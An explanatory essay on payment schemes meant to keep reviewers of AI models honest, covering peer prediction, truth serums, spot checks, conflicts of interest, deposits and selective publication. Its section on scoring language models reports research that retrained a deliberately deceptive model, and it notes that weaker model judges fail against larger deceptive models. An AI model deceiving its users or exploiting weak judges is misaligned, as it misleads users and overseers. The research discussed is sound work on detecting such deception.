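Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a fix that works even if the payer doesn't know the rates, as long as reviewers examine several similar things. Suppose the virologist and her colleague both examine safeguard A. She also examines B, which he never sees, and he examines C, which she never sees. Her score for A starts at 1 if their reports on A agree and 0 if they don't. It then drops by 1 if her report on B agrees with his report on C.

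Honest reviewers agree more often about the same safeguard than about different ones. With the rates above, each of them reports a flaw 31% of the time, so the virologist's average score is

0.778 − (0.31² + 0.69²) = 0.778 − 0.572 = 0.206

If both reviewers always say "no flaw", their answers about A match, but so do their answers about B and C, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. Guessing at random also earns zero on average. If a point is worth $10,000, an honest reviewer earns about $2,058 per safeguard and a flatterer earns nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other equilibrium pays more than the one where everybody works hard and reports honestly.

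The scheme also penalizes occasional flattery more evenly than the quadratic rule does for forecasts, where slight shading barely lowers the expected score. A reviewer who hides one in ten of the flaws she finds loses a tenth of her expected score if her colleague is honest.

The scheme's advantage disappears in one case, when both reviewers swap the labels, reporting "flaw" whenever they find none and the reverse. They then agree as often as honest reviewers do and earn the same, though it is hard to see why a reviewer would do this. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance, however small, that a trusted person is reporting on each task.

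Rare flaws are a more practical problem. With these reviewers, the average honest score is 2 × (0.8 − 0.1)² multiplied by the share of safeguards that have a flaw and by the share that don't. If only 1% have one, the score falls from 0.206 to less than 0.01, or $97 per safeguard, and the payer would have to raise the stakes about twentyfold to restore the original incentive. The score falls because two reviewers who almost always find nothing will agree almost as often when they review different safeguards as when they review the same one.

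The tasks also have to be interchangeable. Crowdsourcing platforms have thousands of photographs to label, and a worker has no reason to expect one to differ from the next. But a review of an AI model might cover its knowledge of virology, its hacking skills and its willingness to deceive its users. An expert and her colleague both know before testing that some of these are more likely to be a problem.

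### Copying the developer's own report

Reviewers can exploit that kind of shared expectation. Gao and colleagues point out that most peer-prediction researchers assume each person has only one piece of information about the thing she is judging. In practice, people usually have several. A student grading an essay can read it properly or glance at its length and grammar. If every student grades by length, their grades will agree on the same essay and differ between essays, which is what Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme rewards.

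Reviewers of an AI model usually have an obvious cue of this kind, the developer's own safety report. Suppose the report lists flaws in a fifth of the areas under review, and both reviewers copy it. They always agree about the same area, so each has an average score of 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32. Without doing any testing, they earn more than the 0.206 they would get by testing honestly. Copying earns zero if the report lists no flaws, but it earns more than honest testing once the report lists flaws in about 12% of areas, even before counting the cost of the work. A developer that discloses a few minor problems therefore makes copying its report more profitable.

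The cue can be meaningless. For example, two reviewers who both report a flaw whenever a safeguard's name begins with a letter from A to M would score about 0.5.

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They consider every scheme that works without knowledge of the rates, works for any group of three or more people, and uses only those people's reports. Under each one, everybody earns more in some situations by reporting a shared cue that takes little effort to find than by doing the work. The payer sees only that the reports are related, and can't tell whether that is because people tested carefully or because they all read the first page of the same document.

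### Spot checks

One proposal is for the payer to obtain a report from someone it trusts on a randomly chosen share of the tasks. The trusted person can make honest mistakes, as long as her report is unbiased. The payer could combine these checks with peer prediction, or it could simply pay a fixed fee for each unchecked report and pay for agreement with the trusted report when there is one.

An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose testing a safeguard costs a reviewer $500 worth of effort, and the trusted expert is as accurate as the reviewers. The payer scores checked reports as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, at $10,000 a point. Instead of testing, reviewers could copy a meaningless cue that indicates "flaw" half the time. On a checked report, honest work earns $2,058 on average and copying earns nothing. Under the simple scheme, honest work is therefore worth its cost if the payer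 checks at least 24% of the reports.

If the payer also uses peer prediction for the unchecked reports, hoping to need fewer checks, it will need nearly three times as many. The checks then have to outweigh what peer prediction pays for copying. Copying earns each reviewer $5,000 on every unchecked safeguard, while honest work earns $1,558 after costs, so the payer has to check 69% of the reports before a group of honest reviewers earns more than a group of copiers.

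Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction never reduces how much checking is needed, under conditions that hold for all the schemes of this type they knew of. The simple scheme also gives a stronger guarantee, because each reviewer does best by being honest whatever the others do. They report that a peer-grading system built on the simple scheme worked well over three years in a large class.

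Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful. The disagreement comes largely from the setting they considered, in which crowds of workers judge more items than any trusted group could sample in useful numbers. Reviews of AI models are few and expensive, and a second expert's time adds modestly to the cost of a release, so spot checks look more suitable here. The payer must still find an expert it can trust without basing her pay on someone else's report. If the developer chooses that expert too, it can reward her for flattery as easily as it can reward the reviewer for it.

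### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed a different way to pay for honesty without knowing the rates in 2004. His Bayesian truth serum asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how the whole group will answer. Someone who gives answer k receives the score

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

where x̄ₖ is the share of the group that gave answer k, ȳₖ is the group's average prediction of that share (a geometric average), and yⱼ is her own prediction for each answer j. The term before the plus sign rewards her for giving an answer that turns out more common than the group predicted. The rest is a penalty for inaccurate predictions, which is zero if she predicts the shares exactly.

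Suppose a very large panel examines the safeguard from the earlier example. Members who find a flaw predict that 64% of the panel will report one, and members who don't find one predict 16%. If the flaw is real, 80% of the panel reports it but the average prediction is 49%, so "flaw" is surprisingly common. It scores ln(0.80/0.487), or about 0.50, while "no flaw" scores −0.75. If there is no flaw, 10% report one and the average prediction is 18%. "Flaw" then scores −0.61 and "no flaw" scores 0.16.

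A virologist who has found a flaw thinks there is a 77% chance it is real. Leaving aside her predictions, she expects to score 0.25 by reporting it and −0.55 by hiding it. The scheme works because her finding is evidence about what others will find. People who found nothing lack that evidence, so she expects their predictions to be too low.

The serum handles universal flattery better than ordinary peer prediction does. If everyone says "no flaw" and expects everyone else to say it, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores ln 1 = 0. An honest panel averages 0.13 on this part of the score. But if both parts have equal weight, the penalties for inaccurate predictions exactly cancel the honest panel's gains, so it earns the same on average as a flattering one. The payer can avoid this by giving less weight to the predictions.

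The guarantee also requires a large group whose members all start from the same beliefs about how common flaws are and how reliably people find them, although the payer needn't know those beliefs. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people in which one expects to score −0.450 if she is honest and 0.298 if she lies.

The failure comes from an adjustment that keeps the version for small groups from taking the logarithm of zero. The adjustment in effect adds one imaginary report of each kind to the count. In a panel of three, this makes a rare answer look surprisingly common. With the rates in the virologist's example, a reviewer who found nothing would earn more by inventing a flaw. The formula starts to reward her for honestly reporting "no flaw" when the panel has nine members, or 28 if only 5% of safeguards are flawed.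 The required size depends on beliefs that the payer doesn't know, so the payer can't be sure that its panel is large enough.

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version of the serum that works for any group of three or more, as long as there are only two possible answers. Suppose the virologist's colleague predicts that 16% of reviewers will report a flaw. If the virologist reports one, the payer raises his prediction by 16 percentage points, to 32%. If she doesn't, the payer lowers it to zero. The payer then uses the quadratic rule to score both this adjusted prediction and her own prediction against a third reviewer's report. When the others are honest, an honest answer moves the colleague's prediction in the direction she believes is right. In the three-person example where the original serum rewarded a lie, the adjusted prediction earns her 0.79 on average for honesty and 0.664 for lying.

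This version brings back the problem of flattery. Dasgupta and Ghosh observe that people who all give the same answer regardless of what they saw earn the highest possible score. The average scores below use the virologist's example, with a cue that is "flaw" half the time. The schemes use different units, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Scheme | Everyone is honest | Everyone says "no flaw" | Everyone copies a meaningless cue |
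|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for matching | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| Peer prediction, quadratic rule | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Subtracting agreement on different tasks | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Truth serum, large panel, without the prediction penalty | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth serum for small groups | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |

Of the five, only the large-panel serum pays most for honesty in both comparisons. It pays nothing for copying because everyone who sees the cue can also predict what the others will say. This protection is weaker if only some of the panel know about the cue.

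### A field with a few dozen experts

If only a few dozen people are qualified to judge some danger, a serum that needs 28 of them for one review is of little use, because many would be unavailable and some would work for the developer or a competitor. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme and the small-group serum need only a handful of reviewers, so a small field doesn't rule them out, but it does make their other assumptions harder to believe.

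One assumption is that reviewers share the same starting beliefs. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, think that people often do, but they know of no situation in which it is reasonable to assume that everyone who makes the same observation will draw the same conclusion from it. For example, people differ in how much they trust their own observations. Experts on the risks of AI may not agree even at the start. A virologist who thinks her colleagues are alarmists may expect them to overestimate how many people will report a flaw. Even after finding a flaw herself, she may expect fewer reports of one than the panel predicts, and the truth serum then gives her a reason to hide it.

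The theory also usually assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Experts who trained in the same laboratories and use the same published tests will tend to miss the same flaws. They then earn money for agreeing even when they have all missed the same flaw, and a reviewer who uses an unusual method to find something the others could not have found loses money for reporting it.

Finally, Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that reviewers don't know whose reports the payer will compare with theirs, and Faltings and colleagues assume that each person takes part only once. But members of a small field meet at the same conferences and work for the same few developers year after year. Even if they never conspire, they can learn how their colleagues usually report, which makes it easier for them all to settle on reporting "no flaw".

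### What people do under these schemes

The clearest warning comes from an experiment by Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams (2014) with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The experimenters paid one group by peer prediction and another a flat fee. They supplied each worker's observation, so they knew what it was, and they also knew the rates in full. According to Kong and colleagues' summary, workers told the truth more often for the flat fee. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, take the experiment as evidence that people are willing and able to coordinate on uninformative answers when a scheme rewards them for it.

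The result is especially awkward for peer prediction because the flat fee gave workers no financial reason to be honest. Many people tell the truth when nothing is at stake, and a payment scheme can prompt them to think strategically. But Kong and colleagues mention two reasons for caution. The task took almost no effort, so the experiment didn't test whether peer prediction makes people work harder. The workers also saw only the payments and weren't told that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real payer would have every reason to tell them.

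Professional reviewers might be more honest than these workers because they care about their reputations, and many would be ashamed to report something they didn't see. But unlike the workers, they have a client who prefers one of the uninformative answers.

Other studies have been more encouraging. A 2016 review by Gao and colleagues cites three in which participants reported truthfully. One is the survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), which used incentives for truth-telling to measure how common questionable research practices are. Such a survey suits these incentives because researchers already know what they have done, so they need no incentive to investigate, and a large profession can supply the many respondents that the truth serum requires. But it is hard to prove that the incentives worked. Nobody knows how many respondents had actually used these practices, so the researchers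 can only compare answers given with and without the incentives.

Burrell and Schoenebeck describe an experiment in which students on an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, graded one another's quizzes for extra credit. Students whose credit depended on a form of peer prediction graded more accurately than the comparison groups. Like reviewers of AI models, the students had to do some work before they knew the answer. But a quiz usually has a correct answer that a careful grader can find, and the students had no client to please.

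Lehmann (2024) reviews the many schemes that have followed Prelec's and suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. That favours spot checks, which a payer can explain to a reviewer in one sentence.

### Luck and caution

Even when honesty earns the most on average, an honest reviewer may earn no more from a single review than one who automatically reports "no flaw". Suppose the virologist and her colleague both examine the same two safeguards. For each safeguard, the payer gives her a point if their reports on it agree and subtracts a point if her report on it agrees with his report on the other one. Her final score is the average of the two results. If both are honest, she scores 1 about 23% of the time, −1 about 2.5% of the time, and 0 in the remaining reviews, roughly three out of four. If she instead says "no flaw" both times, she always scores 0.

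A very cautious reviewer may prefer the certain zero, and so may one who expects to lose her next contract after any negative score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show that this problem is widespread. Peer-prediction schemes usually guarantee that honesty gives the highest average score, which is enough only for people who value every extra point equally. Payers often break this condition, for example by giving a bonus to everyone who scores above a cutoff. Without strong assumptions about how people's observations are related, Zhang and colleagues found no existing scheme that keeps honesty best for everyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones.

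A prize lottery, as in the binarised scoring rule, can fix this. If a score of −1 gives no chance of the prize, a score of 0 gives a 50% chance and a score of 1 guarantees it, an honest virologist wins 60% of the time and a flatterer 50%. Miller and colleagues had already suggested lotteries for cautious people, and Zhang and colleagues prove that lotteries work much more generally.

But a lottery adds luck, so pay becomes an even weaker sign of who worked hard. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the tasks into groups and holding a separate lottery for each. For questions with two possible answers, they also propose that the payer decide in advance how many of each answer it will count, and randomly change some of a reviewer's answers if she gives one too often. A reviewer then gains nothing by giving the common answer more often than she believes it.

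These results concern the payment formulas, and real people may respond differently, as many students did in the lottery experiments by Danz and colleagues.

Luck also matters if the payer wants to use the scores to judge reviewers. Burrell and Schoenebeck used simulations and four semesters of real peer-grading data to test how well payments under various schemes reflect the quality of people's reports. Most schemes did worse than simple baselines. The schemes whose payments tracked quality best were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Adding a statistical model of how graders behave made some schemes both better at tracking quality and less vulnerable, but such a model needs data, and a developer that commissions a few reviews a year won't have much.

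### Scoring language models instead of people

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply the same ideas to language models' answers in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They asked several models the same question and used another model, called the expert, to score the answers. The expert estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model earns a higher score the more its answer improves the prediction. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores, because it only has to use one answer to help predict another.

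Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on questions from 85 fields. They took a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that earlier training had made deceptive, and trained it to give answers that scored well under peer prediction. The new training restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. The usual alternative is to ask a model directly which answer is better. Models used as judges in this way did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with size differences of more than 100 times.

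Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a related method that asks a model whether two responses are about the same source, rather than which is better. When they altered responses to fool the evaluation, their measure still ranked a faithful pair above a problematic one 70 to 77% of the time. Models that judged quality directly did so 54 to 67% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

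These experiments show that agreement between answers can contain useful information about their honesty, even when the scorer couldn't have answered the question. That might help a payer who understands less virology than the virologist. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether the payments would keep her honest. Training can adjust a model to a score over many thousands of examples, and Qiu and colleagues used 120,000 pairs of answers. A human reviewer decides how to respond to a contract based on a few reviews and what she knows about the client. She may also want to protect future contracts, which the models didn't have.

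The theory behind the new methods also has familiar limits. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared starting beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. They prove that approximate honesty can hold without this assumption if the pool of participants and experts is large and diverse enough. Such a pool is easier to assemble from models than from virologists. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their measure can fail if participants add useless overlapping material, which human reviewers could do by repeating passages from the developer's safety report.

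## When the reviewer gains from a favourable report

The payment rules described so far keep a reviewer honest only if she wants nothing but the payment. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), for example, excludes the case of a diner who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. A hired reviewer may likewise have an outside gain, which is anything a favourable report brings her beyond the fee.

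### How far she shades her report

Under the quadratic rule, the reviewer forecasts the risk of a jailbreak and earns at most k. Suppose that her outside gain grows evenly as the risk she reports falls. She gains nothing if she reports that a jailbreak is certain and B dollars if she reports that it is impossible, so a report of r brings her B(1 − r). If she believes the risk is p, her expected total is

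k[1 − p(1 − p)] − k(r − p)² + B(1 − r)

The first small reduction in r costs her almost nothing, because the penalty depends on the square of the shading, but it brings her part of B straight away. She keeps lowering the report until a further reduction would cost as much as it brings, which happens when 2k(p − r) = B. Her best report is therefore

r = p − B/(2k)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

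B can come from the prospect of future work as well as from a bribe. Suppose that reporting no risk of a jailbreak, rather than a certain one, would raise the reviewer's chance of a $40,000 contract by ten percentage points. B is then $4,000. With k = $10,000, she would report a probability 20 points lower than she believes, such as 10% when she believes 30%. This costs her $400 in expected fees but adds $800 to the expected value of the contract.

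No value of k removes the shading entirely. To limit it to two percentage points, the developer has to raise k to $100,000, and an almost honest reviewer whose true estimate is 30% then expects a fee of about $79,000. If B is $1 million, the same limit requires a k of $25 million.

The formula shifts every report down by the same 20 points, so a reader who knew B and k could add them back. But every reviewer who believes the risk is below 20% reports zero, so the reader couldn't tell a 1% risk from a 19% one. The logarithmic rule avoids this problem. With b = $2,600 and the same outside gain, a reviewer who believes 30% reports about 13%, and one who believes 1% reports about 0.4%.

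The gain may also depend on whether the reviewer's report meets a threshold. Suppose the developer will rehire her, which is worth $4,000 to her, only if she reports a risk of 20% or less. With k = $10,000, she reports 20% even if she believes the risk is 83%, because the false report costs her slightly less than $4,000. k would have to be $10 million to limit this misreporting to reviewers who believe the risk is below 22%.

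Here it helps to ask only whether the risk is above 20% and pay for the answer with a two-way bet, as in the earlier cutoff example. The bet achieves the same restriction with a maximum payment of $160,000, because its penalty for a wrong answer rises steeply from the cutoff. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier likewise recommends concentrating penalties near the thresholds where a false report would change the payer's decision.

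### What the outside gain consists of

The payer needs a rough estimate of B to choose k. Repeat contracts are among the easier gains to estimate, because the developer knows what it pays for a review and how many it plans to buy. It is harder to estimate how much a flattering report improves the reviewer's chance of getting the next contract, and a developer that knows may not want to disclose it.

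A reviewer's other business with the developer can be worth much more than the review. A consultancy might earn $50,000 from a review and $5 million from helping the same company install software. The accounts show what such business is worth, so a payer can demand disclosure or refuse to hire anyone who has it. But the payer can only guess how much of that business depends on the review.

Continued access has no market price. An organisation that studies unreleased models needs developers to give it access, and its publications, donations and recruitment may depend on that. A payer could ask how much money the organisation would accept to give up access for a year, but the organisation would have an incentive to exaggerate if the payer planned to compensate it.

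A job offer includes a salary and perhaps shares whose value nobody can predict. If a job would be worth $5 million more to the virologist than her present career, and a reassuring report raises her chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, her expected gain from the report is $1 million. She may not have applied for the job or told anyone she wants it.

Friendship is the hardest incentive to offset with payment. Miller and colleagues mention raters who withhold bad ratings because they want to be nice or fear retaliation. A reviewer who has spent two weeks with the developer's safety team may not want to embarrass them, and she might be insulted by an offer of money to overcome her reluctance.

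In every case, the gain she expects affects her report, whether or not she would actually receive it. A developer that has never punished a critical reviewer may still employ reviewers who fear that it will, so even the developer may not know B. A reviewer can also gain from an unfavourable report. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) cites reports of authors who used fake reviews on Amazon to promote their own books or attack competing ones. A reviewer with ties to a rival developer might similarly exaggerate a risk, and the formula then gives a report above her true belief.

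### Paying to cancel a known interest

If the payer knows what the reviewer stands to gain, it can adjust her fee to cancel that gain. In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor rents it. Under Boutilier's compensation rule, the mayor pays her a proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision that follows her forecast. Her total is then just the score, so she does best by being honest. Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty such an expert's best choice has this form.

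The forecaster may refuse these terms. If she expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway, she can decline to forecast and keep the whole benefit. To make sure she takes part, the mayor has to guarantee her at least as much as she would get from the decision she likes best. This means paying her for what she loses when the decision goes against her.

Suppose the virologist expects to gain $50,000 if the developer releases its model, and the developer will withhold the model if she reports a risk above 20%. Boutilier assumes that the payer eventually learns the outcome whatever the payer decides, as the mayor will learn whether it rained. A withheld model may never have an outcome, so the developer can use the flat payment of $8,400 for a blocking report described earlier and add the $50,000 she would lose. She then receives $58,400 for a report that blocks the release and only the scored fee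 for one that allows it, so she has no reason to misstate which side of 20% the risk is on.

The developer has to know quite precisely how much the release is worth to the reviewer, here $50,000. If it is worth less than $48,400, the reviewer earns more by blocking it even if she thinks there is no risk. If it is worth more than $54,800, she earns more by letting it through even if she is certain that a jailbreak exists. Estimating a large interest to within 10% doesn't help much when the scored fee is small, because the error alone can exceed the most she could lose on the score.

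Boutilier shows that a payer who is unsure how much the expert stands to gain can limit the damage but not remove it. If the payer knows each of the expert's possible benefits to within a range of δ dollars, and always takes the same point in the range as its estimate, such as the middle, the expert can gain at most δ by misreporting. A steep enough penalty for false forecasts then keeps the expert's report close to the truth. Small misreports change the decision only near the threshold, where the payer is almost indifferent between its options. The payer could also keep its threshold secret, but this only weakens the temptation to misreport, since the expert can guess the threshold.

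The payer might ask the reviewer how much her interest in the decision is worth to her. According to Boutilier, preliminary results from work with Tuomas Sandholm suggest that no rule can generally get her to report both that value and her forecast honestly if the payer then makes the decision that is best for itself. If the payer hires several experts who each have an interest and must be persuaded to take part, the total subsidy generally grows in proportion to their number.

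Boutilier therefore suggests choosing experts whose interests match the payer's or are small compared with what the payer has at stake. This advice is useful for a private critique, but in a public assessment the developer may itself create the interest that the rule is supposed to cancel. It could deduct $50,000 from the virologist's fee under the contract and quietly offer her $100,000 of future work, so the scheme needs a payer that wants the truth.

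### When every reviewer wants the same answer

Peer prediction can also allow for outside gains by using larger payments. Jurca and Faltings set the payments so that a reviewer expects to earn more by being honest than by lying, with a margin large enough to offset whatever the reviewer might gain elsewhere by lying. In their example, a homeowner called Alice rates a plumber, and a website pays her only if her rating matches another customer's. It pays $1.54 for a matching good rating and $2.62 for a matching bad one. If the plumber did good work, Alice thinks there is an 87% chance that the other customer was satisfied, so she expects $1.34 from a good rating and $0.34 from a bad one. If he did bad work, the chance falls to 39%, and she expects $0.60 from a good rating and $1.60 from a bad one. In both cases, she expects to earn $1 more from the website by rating him honestly.

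If Alice were the plumber's sister and stood to gain $50 from a good rating, the website would have to multiply its payments by 50 just to make her indifferent. It would then spend about $70 on an average honest review.

This calculation depends on Alice believing the other customer will be honest. If every reviewer has the same outside gain, she has less reason to believe it. In the earlier peer-prediction example, reporting a flaw was worth $2,314 more to the virologist than hiding it, provided her colleague was honest. If a report of "no flaw" brings her an extra $3,000 from the developer, she hides the flaw. The payer can restore her incentive to report it by raising all the peer-prediction payments by a third.

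But her colleague wants the $3,000 too. If she expects him to say "no flaw" whatever he finds, honesty costs her $3,862 in peer-prediction payments as well as the $3,000. Raising the peer-prediction payments by a third increases the $3,862 loss to about $5,150. Larger payments therefore strengthen both the honest equilibrium and the one in which both reviewers always say "no flaw".

Subtracting agreement on different tasks, as Dasgupta and Ghosh propose, does somewhat better. At $10,000 a point, honesty remains an equilibrium until the outside gain exceeds about $6,600 for each hidden flaw. But if her colleague always says "no flaw", she scores zero on average whether she tests carefully or does nothing, so an outside gain of one dollar makes flattery her best choice.

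Jurca and Faltings also designed payments to prevent reviewers from settling on a common answer. With four or more reviewers, the payer rewards a report when all but one of the others agree with it, and gives a small bonus to anyone who contradicts a unanimous group. Always saying "no flaw" is then no longer an equilibrium among reviewers who care only about the payments. If the reviewers also share an outside gain from a favourable report, the bonus for a lone dissenter has to exceed that gain. A bonus that large would tempt reviewers to invent a flaw when they had found none, unless the payer also raised its other payments.

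They also describe a case that no payment rule can solve, in which all the reviewers collude and can compensate one another for losses. The group then chooses whichever reports bring in the most money in total, regardless of the truth. Reviewers of AI models may not need to compensate one another, because the developer can compensate each of them separately.

Spot checks are more robust because, as Gao and colleagues note, they work on each reviewer separately. Suppose the payer checks a quarter of the reports against a trusted expert who has no outside gain and is as accurate as the virologist's colleague. To outweigh a $3,000 outside gain, the payer must make the payments on checked reports a little over five times as large as in the original example. That is enough even if the virologist expects every other reviewer to flatter.

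### Deposits that reviewers can lose

Large stakes cost the payer less if the reviewer puts up part of the money. Suppose the developer uses k = $100,000 and the virologist pays $69,000 at the start, which the developer keeps whatever happens. If she believes there is a 30% chance that the outside team will find a jailbreak and reports this honestly, she expects to earn $10,000 overall, but she loses $18,000 if the team does find one. To offset an outside gain of $1 million this way, she would have to put up nearly $20 million.

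*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIGIL, a registry of "skills" (packages of instructions and tools that people add to AI agents) whose auditors put down deposits. At least five auditors examine each skill and vote on whether it is safe. Auditors with better records have more voting weight, and the registry accepts a skill if "safe" gets at least 60% of the weighted vote, excluding abstentions. Auditors who vote with the outcome earn up to a base reward, depending on their records, while those who vote against it lose twice the base reward from their deposits.

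The analysis of bribery assumes that a rational briber pays less than the forfeit, and a note on the payoffs also assumes that the bribe is smaller than the reward. Neither condition is necessary. An auditor who takes a bribe and ends up in the minority loses both her reward and the forfeit, so she earns more by reporting honestly as long as the bribe is smaller than the two combined. With a $10,000 reward and a $20,000 forfeit, this limit is $30,000. The design does not stop a developer with more at stake from offering $40,000.

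The same weighted majority of auditors decides whether a vote was wrong. In their proof that honesty is the only equilibrium, Shen and colleagues assume that the other 19 auditors in a group of 20 vote honestly. If most auditors have the same outside gain and vote to approve a dangerous skill, the honest ones lose their deposits.

A later audit can reverse the decision if someone produces evidence of harm. The auditors who approved the skill then forfeit money, and those who opposed it share 40% of the forfeited money. Suppose three auditors of equal standing approve a skill and two oppose it, with the same $10,000 reward and $20,000 forfeit. Each dissenter loses $20,000 at first and later receives $12,000. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this share may not cover dissenters' full losses, though dissenters also receive a bonus to their reputation scores.

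Raising the forfeit would deter larger bribes, but it would also punish honest mistakes. An auditor who is right 80% of the time breaks even when the forfeit is four times the reward. In the SIGIL simulations, such auditors lost money with that forfeit over 600 rounds, because the system pays less than the full reward until an auditor has built a record. They made a profit when the forfeit was twice the reward. Reviewers of frontier models would probably be wrong more often about the hardest questions, and large forfeits would give them a reason to avoid those questions or give the answer they expect from the majority.

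A developer could avoid the problem of a flattering majority by deciding for itself which reports were wrong, but then the reviewer would try to guess what the developer already thinks. Miller and colleagues mention research on "Yes Men", employees who say what they expect the boss to say. If an employee knows something about the boss's opinion, the boss cannot fully work out the employee's own information from the report. The developer would also have a financial reason to find fault with critical reports, unless forfeited deposits went to charity, as in Knuteson's scheme.

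### Whether reputation is enough

Reviewers might not need a special payment rule if flattery ruined their reputations. Readers would stop believing a reviewer known to flatter, so a developer that wanted to reassure readers would gain nothing by hiring her. Her future income would then depend on being honest.

This argument is strongest when a reviewer makes many forecasts that readers can check. Suppose she reports a 10% risk of a jailbreak for each of 20 models. If she is honest and well informed, outside teams should find jailbreaks in about two of them. If she actually believed the risk was 30%, and was right, they should find about six. A reader who distrusts any reviewer when five or more of the models are jailbroken would catch one who understated the risk this way 76% of the time, and would wrongly accuse an honest one 4% of the time.

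Few reviewers make 20 comparable forecasts in a year, and the method is much slower for rare events. If a reviewer reports 1% risks as 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the events will happen in 100 forecasts. For claims that nobody can check, readers may never learn that the reviewer flattered the developer.

A reviewer's record can even reward flattery if readers count the absence of bad news as success. In SIGIL, an auditor who approves a skill gains 15 points of reputation if it gets through a monitoring period without incident, and loses 30 if someone later proves it malicious. If we ignore the gradual decay of old points, an auditor who always joins a majority in approving skills gains reputation overall as long as fewer than a third of those skills are proved malicious.

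For reputation to deter shading, the expected loss from exposure also has to exceed the outside gain. Suppose exposure would cost the virologist $200,000 in future work. If shading by 20 points brings her $800, even a 1% chance of exposure should deter her. If B is $1 million, the same shading brings her $200,000, and only certain exposure would offset it. A reviewer who expects to leave for a job with the developer has less to lose from exposure, because she won't need readers to trust her next review.

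Developers must also care what readers think. An insurer that loses money by trusting a poor review has reason to remember who wrote it, and a developer that needs insurance has reason to hire a reviewer the insurer trusts. But if any company with a certificate gets legal protection, the certificate is valuable even when nobody believes it.

Concern for reputation can also distort reports. Miller and colleagues cite a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which raters want to convince others of their expertise and do not fully reveal what they know in any equilibrium. A reviewer who finds something surprising may worry that readers will take it for a mistake, so she has a reason to move her report towards what they expect.

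The reviewer also has a reputation among developers, who often know more than the public about how she behaves during a review, including which findings she insisted on and which she agreed to soften. If developers can recognise a lenient reviewer and readers cannot, wanting future work gives her a reason to write flattering reports.

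## When the developer chooses the reviewers and what is published

Even if the payments make every reviewer honest, a developer can mislead readers by choosing which reviewers to hire and, unless the contract forbids it, which reports to publish.

In a hypothetical case, three honest reviewers each score a model's safety out of 100, and the right score is 60. Their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. Each reviewer is right on average, but if the developer publishes only the highest score, readers see 68.5 on average, because the highest of three such scores is on average 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations above the right score. With five reviewers, the highest score averages 71.6, about 1.16 standard deviations too high. The published score is too low only if every reviewer's score is too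 low, which happens one time in eight with three reviewers and one time in 32 with five.

The excess is proportional to the standard deviation, so a developer gains most from hiding reports on questions where experts disagree most. The excess is smaller when reviewers share errors. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.5, the excess with three reviewers falls from 8.5 points to 6, because the developer is choosing among more similar reports.

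A reader who knew she was seeing the best of three scores could correct for this by subtracting 8.5 points. Her estimate would still be less precise than the average of all three scores, with a standard error of 7.5 points rather than 5.8.

### Whether readers should treat silence as bad news

Economists call the practice ratings shopping, after companies that collect several credit ratings for a bond and publish the best. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) notes that some earlier models, including one by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), rely on naive investors, who don't allow for the ratings they haven't seen and so are systematically deceived.

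Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom had argued in 1981 that sensible readers can't be fooled this way. Suppose ten developers each commission one review and receive scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. If none of them publishes, readers assume that each scored the average, 55, so those with 60 or more gain by publishing. Readers can then infer that the silent developers scored 50 or less, with an average of 30, so those with 40 and 50 publish too. For the same reason, the developer with 30 publishes, and then the one with 20. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and readers can infer its score.

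The argument assumes that readers can trust a published report to be genuine, which they can if the reviewers are honest and sign their work. It also assumes that publishing has no downside for the developer. But a report on how a model could help someone grow a pathogen should stay secret whatever its conclusion, and if good reports stay secret too, readers can infer less from a missing one. A developer could address this by publishing only the score. Readers must also notice that a report is missing and act on it. An insurer deciding whether to cover a developer might, but few people who use a chatbot will ask whether any reviews were left unpublished.

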